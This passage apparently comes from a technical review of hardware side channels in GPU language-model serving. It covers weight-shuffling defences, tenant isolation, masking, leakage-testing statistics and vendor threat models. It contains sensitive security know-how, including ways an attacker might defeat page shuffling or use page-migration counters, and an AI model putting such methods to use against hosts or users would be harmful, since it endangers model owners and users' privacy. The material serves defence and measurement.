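The defence loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages around GPU memory. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy transfers, which slows any attempt to copy the memory over the bus. Copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds.

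Without the defence, Jain and colleagues could reassemble up to 11 GB of a copied Llama model in about eight hours by trying different arrangements of its pieces. With the defence, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time, because 64 MB is 32 pages, which can be ordered in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways.

An attacker might not need to try every page order, though. If a company has retrained a public model, most pages of the retrained model may closely resemble pages of the original, and the attacker could match the two sets instead of guessing the order. Jain and colleagues don't report testing this.

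The overhead is low. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow the model afterwards. The dummy transfers made an 8-billion-parameter model take 9.1 seconds longer to load and a 30-billion-parameter model take 35.5 seconds longer.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, along with timing, power, data left in memory or caches, and all attacks on training. They assume the attacker already knows the architecture, so the defence does little about structural leakage. Its dummy transfers could also slow other tenants on the same PCIe switch. The defence is most useful on servers without confidential computing, where the weights would otherwise cross the bus unencrypted.

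### Separate tenants, counters and clocks

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes every attack that needs a shared chip, but a tenant who needs only one of seven MIG partitions would have to pay for up to seven times as much hardware. MIG partitions give weaker protection. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent messages between partitions at 8,100 bits per second, with 4% of the bits wrong.

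Tenants on different GPUs may still share host memory, so Song and colleagues suggest putting the tenants on separate memory controllers. Renting the whole server removes other tenants.

None of this protects a customer from the cloud provider. Hunt and colleagues note that even a dedicated cloud server runs the provider's virtualisation software, which still has access to the traffic between the host and the GPU.

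Operators can also limit the measurements available to each tenant. Wang and Oswald observe that GPUs expose performance counters more openly than CPUs do. Restricting the counters would stop attacks that read NVLink traffic, PCIe throughput or the power draw of a shared GPU, and the only drawback is some inconvenience for developers. Attackers could still time their own programs.

Making the attacker's clock less precise gives limited protection against leaks from slow signals. Suppose the victim's activity lengthens each read from 870 to 950 nanoseconds, and the attacker's clock ticks only once per microsecond. The attacker can time 1,000 reads together and compare 870 microseconds with 950. This works when the activity lasts for seconds, as it does when a language model writes an answer. A coarse clock is more effective against very short events, such as the memory blocking on the RTX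 4060.

### Physical signals

Protecting weights from a probe or antenna usually requires changes to the chip or its casing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe several methods, including masking, which combines a secret value with random numbers. The chip might split a weight of 3 into 10 and −7 in one run, and into −2 and 5 in the next. It multiplies both parts by the input and adds the results, so the answer is correct, but neither part alone reveals the weight. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and an observer can still use the duration of each layer to recognise the phases of a job.

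Balanced logic makes the same number of bits flip in every operation, but it also makes the chip larger and slower. A metal enclosure weakens radio signals without slowing the chip, but it doesn't stop someone from putting a current clamp around the power cables. Mohammadi and colleagues list the type of overhead for each method but don't give percentages, so the overhead of any of them on a large GPU is hard to estimate.

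### Countermeasures by observer

The table shows what each countermeasure hides from each observer. A dash means that it offers little or no protection.

| Countermeasure | Remote user | Tenant on another GPU | Tenant on the same GPU | Host software | Bus probe | Antenna or power meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of network messages | Message sizes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dummy decode steps and tokens | Answer length | Answer length | Answer length | Answer length | Answer length | Answer length |
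| Delayed replies (*Mirage*) | Reuse of cached prompts | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fixed schedule (Telekine) | Command sizes and times | Changes in bus traffic | – | Command sizes and times | Command sizes and times | – |
| ORAM for external memory | – | – | – | Addresses | Addresses | – |
| Compressed, equal-sized bins (NeuroPlug) | – | – | – | Layer sizes | Layer sizes | – |
| Shuffled layout (*CloakLM*) | – | – | – | – | Order of weights | – |
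| Whole GPU per tenant | – | – | Activity on the chip | – | – | – |
| Separate memory controllers | – | Delays in host memory | – | – | – | – |
| Restricted counters | – | Counter readings | Counter readings | – | – | – |
| Masking | – | – | – | – | – | Individual weights |
| Metal enclosure | – | – | – | – | – | Radio signals only |

Most customers would need more than one of these defences. Suppose a hospital runs a private chatbot on a rented confidential GPU and doesn't trust the server's owner. Fixed prompt and answer lengths, together with oblivious tokenisation, would hide much of what the owner could otherwise learn. The owner would still see when each request arrived. To hide that too, the server could process one request every six seconds, day and night, using dummies when no real request was waiting. If staff sent 1,000 requests a day, 93% of the 14,400 daily slots would hold dummies.

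## Measuring leakage and deciding whether it matters

Defences take time and hardware, so an operator needs to know how much a job leaks before adding them. The 2022 judgement that the Graphcore chip doesn't leak much gives no amount, so no experiment could prove it wrong. A testable claim would name an observer, a secret, a limit and a number of observations. It might read: "A tenant on another GPU who takes a million readings can correctly tell, no more than 55% of the time, which of two equally long prompts the model is processing."

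### Comparing two secrets

The basic test is to run the same job with two different secrets and compare the traces. The tester should keep the model, software, clock speed and other jobs on the server the same, and randomize the order of the runs. Other controls depend on the claim being tested. For example, if the claim is that a trace reveals a prompt's content, the two prompts should have the same number of tokens, and so should their answers. Otherwise the test may only detect a difference in length.

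Comparing average times can miss a leak. Suppose one secret always produces readings of 870 nanoseconds, and another produces readings that alternate between 850 and 890. The averages are equal, but a single reading is enough to tell the secrets apart. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) point out in *SILENT* that two common tools for testing software miss differences of this kind. Their tool compares quantiles, the values below which a given share of the readings fall.

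A null control shows what score the test gives when there is nothing to find. The tester runs the same workload under two labels and uses the detector to try to separate them. The score can be above 0.5 even then. In one test, Song and colleagues let the attacker reverse the detector, so they used the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC. That score can't fall below 0.5, so chance can only raise it. With about 33 trials per condition, two identical workloads scored 0.55. A workload with their memory-padding defence scored 0.53, which might look like a small leak if the tester expected exactly 0.5.

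If a test finds no leakage, the tester also has to show that it could have detected some. Song and colleagues saw no delay when the attacker and victim used different memory controllers. They then measured the same victim from its own controller and saw a large delay, which showed that the victim had been active.

The attacker's classifier needs to be tested on fresh runs, because readings taken close together share the same drift and background activity. When Song and colleagues tuned a detector on the first ten requests and tested it on the last ten, its balanced accuracy was 0.885. Mixing early and late requests in both sets inflated the score to 0.956. Testing after the victim's program restarts is harder, and testing on another machine is harder still.

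Tests of a defence should also let the attacker adapt to it. The attacker should know how the defence works, retrain the classifier on defended traces and change the measurements if that helps. A classifier trained on undefended traces may fail only because defended traces differ from its training data.

Finally, the useful measure of leakage is how much the trace adds to a guess based on public facts and anything else the attacker can already see, such as how busy the GPU is. When Song and colleagues let answers end naturally, about two thirds still stopped at the 256-token limit. Someone who knew only the limit could therefore guess 256 tokens every time and be exactly right for about two thirds of the answers, without measuring anything.

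### How many readings a test needs

Suppose the secret changes the average reading by $d$, and individual readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of $s$. With $n$ independent readings per condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The tester sets a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, and the real shift has to exceed the threshold by enough to keep misses rare. This requires

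$$n = \frac{2(z_a+z_b)^2s^2}{d^2}$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. For 5% each, in a test that looks for a shift in one direction, both are 1.645.

Song and colleagues' language model slowed the attacker's reads by about 6 nanoseconds. If the noise were 60 nanoseconds, an assumed figure, the test would need about 2,200 readings per condition. The attacker's program took about 800 readings per second on one of their servers, so this would take less than three seconds per condition. Smaller shifts need far more readings:

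| Shift | Readings per condition, with noise of 60 ns |
|---|---|
| 80 ns | 13 |
| 6 ns | 2,200 |
| 1 ns | 78,000 |
| 0.3 ns | 870,000 |

A test with too few readings can make a leaky system look safe. With 40 readings per condition, the same test would detect the 6-nanosecond shift only about 12% of the time, so it would usually find no significant difference whether or not there was a leak.

A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which leaks the test has ruled out. On the rented server, Song and colleagues' AUC for a victim on another memory controller was 0.551, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.70. That interval includes both 0.5, which is chance, and 0.65, which would make a useful detector. Their later measurement on the two-CPU server, where the shift was 0.3 nanoseconds, is much better evidence that separate controllers work. Similarly, an attack that fails in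 all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 15%.

In a talk at the OpenSSL Conference, Kario (2025) proposed a strict rule for cryptographic software. A developer can be reasonably sure there is no leak if the statistical test finds nothing and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is narrower than one CPU clock cycle. If the interval is wider, the developer needs more data. At 3 GHz, one cycle is a third of a nanosecond. With 60 nanoseconds of noise, getting the interval that narrow would take about a million independent readings per condition.

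### Choosing a limit

With enough readings, almost any two workloads will show some difference, so the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues built a test that includes this limit and tried it on KyberSlash, a leak of about 20 clock cycles in an older version of the Kyber encryption software. The test did not detect the leak with the limit set at 100 nanoseconds, which other researchers had suggested for attacks over a local network, but did detect it with the limit set at one clock cycle.

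A shift of about 20 cycles, or about 7 nanoseconds at 3 GHz, revealed when Song and colleagues' language model was working. Under a limit of 100 nanoseconds, that leak would have counted as negligible. The limit therefore has to depend on the observer, because a tenant on the same server can measure much smaller differences than most people across a network. Even the network figure is disputed, because Kario measured single-cycle differences with a few hundred thousand readings, although over a loopback connection.

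### Drift and correlated readings

The sample-size formula assumes that the readings are independent and that their normal level stays constant. Neither was true of Song and colleagues' readings, whose normal level could drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds in a minute. Suppose it rises steadily by 300 nanoseconds per minute. A tester who takes 2,200 readings with one secret and then 2,200 with the other will see a difference of nearly 14 nanoseconds from drift alone, more than twice the real signal. Taking more readings in the same order increases this error because the midpoints of the two batches are then further apart in time.

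The tester can cancel most of the drift by switching between the secrets every few readings and comparing neighbouring readings. In Song and colleagues' data, comparing readings across time gave an AUC of 0.67, while comparing neighbouring pairs separated the two conditions perfectly. But a real attacker usually can't use this method, because it requires knowing which condition each reading came from.

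Correlation is harder to notice. If one slow reading makes the next likely to be slow too, the second adds little new information. When the correlation between neighbouring readings is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, $n$ readings are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.9$, the 2,200 readings are worth about 115, and the test needs about 41,000. A tester who ignored the correlation would also get false alarms about 35% of the time instead of 5%.

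This probably happened with an earlier tool, which Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues presented in *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels*. The tool reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS, but the researchers couldn't find one in the code. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues re-examined the data and found a strong positive correlation between readings.

They also deliberately created correlation between readings by having a program read either the same 512 KB of memory every time or a random 512 KB from a 32 MB region. They estimated that the dependence lasted about 29 readings on average in the first case and 132 in the second, because each random read changed which address translations were in the CPU's cache. To preserve this correlation when estimating the noise, their tool resamples whole blocks of consecutive readings.

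### From laboratory labels to a blind observer

Researchers usually know when the victim is active, what it is running and where each request begins. They need this information to score an attack, but an observer in a data centre wouldn't have it. Song and colleagues' results get worse as the tests become more realistic:

| Test | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large or small artificial transfers | Exact times of each transfer | AUC 1.000 |
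| Real language model, active or idle | Half-second intervals that the researchers labelled | AUC 0.888 |
| Later requests to the same model | A detector set on earlier requests | AUC 0.824 |
| Output lengths in a new run | Calibration from an earlier run | Requests separated cleanly in six of nine runs |

The first test also used a much stronger signal, so missing labels don't explain the whole decline. AUC also overstates an attacker's ability because it measures only how well readings can be ranked, and a real attacker has to choose a threshold before knowing the answers.

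Scores can leave out failed runs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used driver delays to send messages between GPU partitions, but the messages got through in only about half the runs. Accuracy can also fall on an unfamiliar machine, as it did for their language-model classifier.

Laboratory results are still useful to a defender because they suggest what a better-informed attacker could do, and attackers can improve their software. However, a perfect score with known labels shows that a signal exists, not that an outside attacker could use it.

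### Repeated observations

Suppose an observer can distinguish only $K$ different traces. Then one observation reveals at most

$$I(X;T) \le H(T) \le \log_2 K$$

bits about the secret $X$. If a server pads every answer to one of 11 lengths, for example, the length reveals at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5, bits. The actual amount was 2 bits in the earlier padding example, because most answers ended up at the longest lengths. The bound holds however clever the attacker's classifier is, but $K$ has to count every difference the observer can measure. Fixed lengths don't give $K=11$ if the time per token also varies.

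Over $n$ observations, the total leakage is at most $n\log_2 K$ bits, and never more than the attacker's initial uncertainty about the secret. An attacker who can choose the inputs may get close to this bound. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the remaining possibilities, 20 answers are enough to pick one out of a million.

Even a weak signal can reveal a secret if an observer can measure it repeatedly. If an observer can guess a yes-or-no secret with 60% accuracy from each trace, one trace supplies only 0.03 bits. With 101 traces of the same secret and independent errors, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Repetition works for a lasting secret, such as which model a server runs, but much less well for a prompt that a user sends only once. It also doesn't help if the error is the same every time. For example, if a model's refusals are as long as its answers, observing more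 of them won't make length useful for telling them apart.

### Is coarse leakage a security problem?

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the GH200 leak a security issue because the leakage is coarse and tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require the two tenants to share an NVLink connection, and that tenants on servers with several GH200 modules could still affect each other through the driver.

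That reply deals with NVIDIA's second reason but not with coarseness. NVIDIA's description fits the attacks demonstrated in the paper, which identified programs and estimated token counts. But the paper also describes a finer attack that uses the GH200's page-migration counters. An attacker with a page in the same 2 MB region as the victim's data could bring the region's counter close to its limit, let the victim run, and then count how many more reads it takes to trigger a migration. The paper says this could reveal, to within 5%, how many times the victim read the region, but presents it as a future extension.

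In *CloakLM*, Jain and colleagues also set timing attacks aside as coarse and "substantially weaker" than attacks that recover weights. This makes sense for a defence against weight theft, but it would be a poor reason for a chatbot operator to ignore timing, because the operator must also protect users' privacy.

Coarse information may have some value even for model theft. Adnan Siraj Rakin writes in *Spilling the Neural Tea* (April 2026), a post on the blog of the computer-architecture society SIGARCH, that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of large language models. But a thief may only need a model that behaves like the original, and Rakin argues that facts such as how many weights are zero, or how many bits each weight uses, could help the thief train one. How much they would help is still unclear, and Rakin calls for research on this.

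Users may want to keep even a coarse fact secret, such as whether a model refused their request. If a model refuses 1% of requests, learning whether it refused a given request reveals only about 0.08 bits on average, but nearly all the harm falls on the few users whose requests it refused. A low average is therefore not enough by itself to show that a leak is harmless.

### What makers of confidential hardware promise

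According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's confidential mode covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the encryption, and attempts to restore old software or replay old data. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Timing and traffic analysis appear in neither list.

The paper's "Side-Channel Attacks" section covers a different problem. NVIDIA stops a server's management computer, which technicians can use to control the machine remotely, from reaching tenants' data through the GPU. Confidential mode also disables a hardware debugging connection. According to a separate section, NVIDIA turns off performance counters because attackers could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. (A development mode keeps the encryption but leaves the counters available.) None of these measures hides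 the size or timing of encrypted transfers. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gave the same lists and described the same protections, so NVIDIA's published position barely changed in two years.

Intel is more explicit. According to Hornetz and colleagues, its threat model for TDX excludes side channels that arise from shared parts of the processor, such as caches. Their recovery of prompts from tokenisation was therefore outside what Intel promises to prevent. In November 2025, they notified Intel and several companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

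A hardware maker has good reasons to promise encryption and access control but not freedom from leakage. It can define and test the first two, whereas leakage depends partly on software that customers write. Developers can also fix some leaks more easily than a chip designer could, as the data-oblivious tokeniser shows. But customers then need to know that they are responsible for dealing with leakage. In a survey that Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues cite, more than 60% of participating cryptography developers used no tool to check for timing leaks. Developers of machine-learning software, who have less reason to think about side channels, probably check even less often.

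The exclusion is also harder to justify for a TEE than for ordinary software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, excludes side channels that only someone on the same machine can exploit. That is reasonable when the user trusts the machine's owner, but a TEE is meant for users who don't, and the owner is best placed to watch the bus, the caches and the power supply.

### Questions that decide a case

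Who can observe the job depends mostly on who controls the hardware. A hospital that runs a model on its own locked server may need to consider only remote users. On a rented server, it also has to consider the provider and perhaps other tenants. It can reasonably leave out one of these observers if a safeguard, such as exclusive use of the server, keeps that observer away or makes an attack impractical.

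Which information counts as secret depends on whose interests are at stake. If a hospital runs an unchanged public model, an observer learns little of value from leaked layer sizes. The length of an answer may matter more, especially if an observer can infer from it that the model refused to answer a patient's question.

The next step is to determine whether the trace still depends on the secret once the observer knows everything public. Sometimes this is clear from the design. For example, if every answer takes exactly 1,024 decode steps, the number of steps can't reveal the answer's length. Otherwise, testers have to compare traces from the actual hardware, because caches and power limits can make behaviour vary even when it looks fixed in the code.

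How small a leak must be to be harmless depends on how often an observer can measure the same secret. At 0.01 bits per observation, learning a 20-bit secret takes at least 2,000 observations. An observer can collect that many in about 33 minutes from a server that handles one request per second with the same secret weights, but not from a private conversation that happens once.
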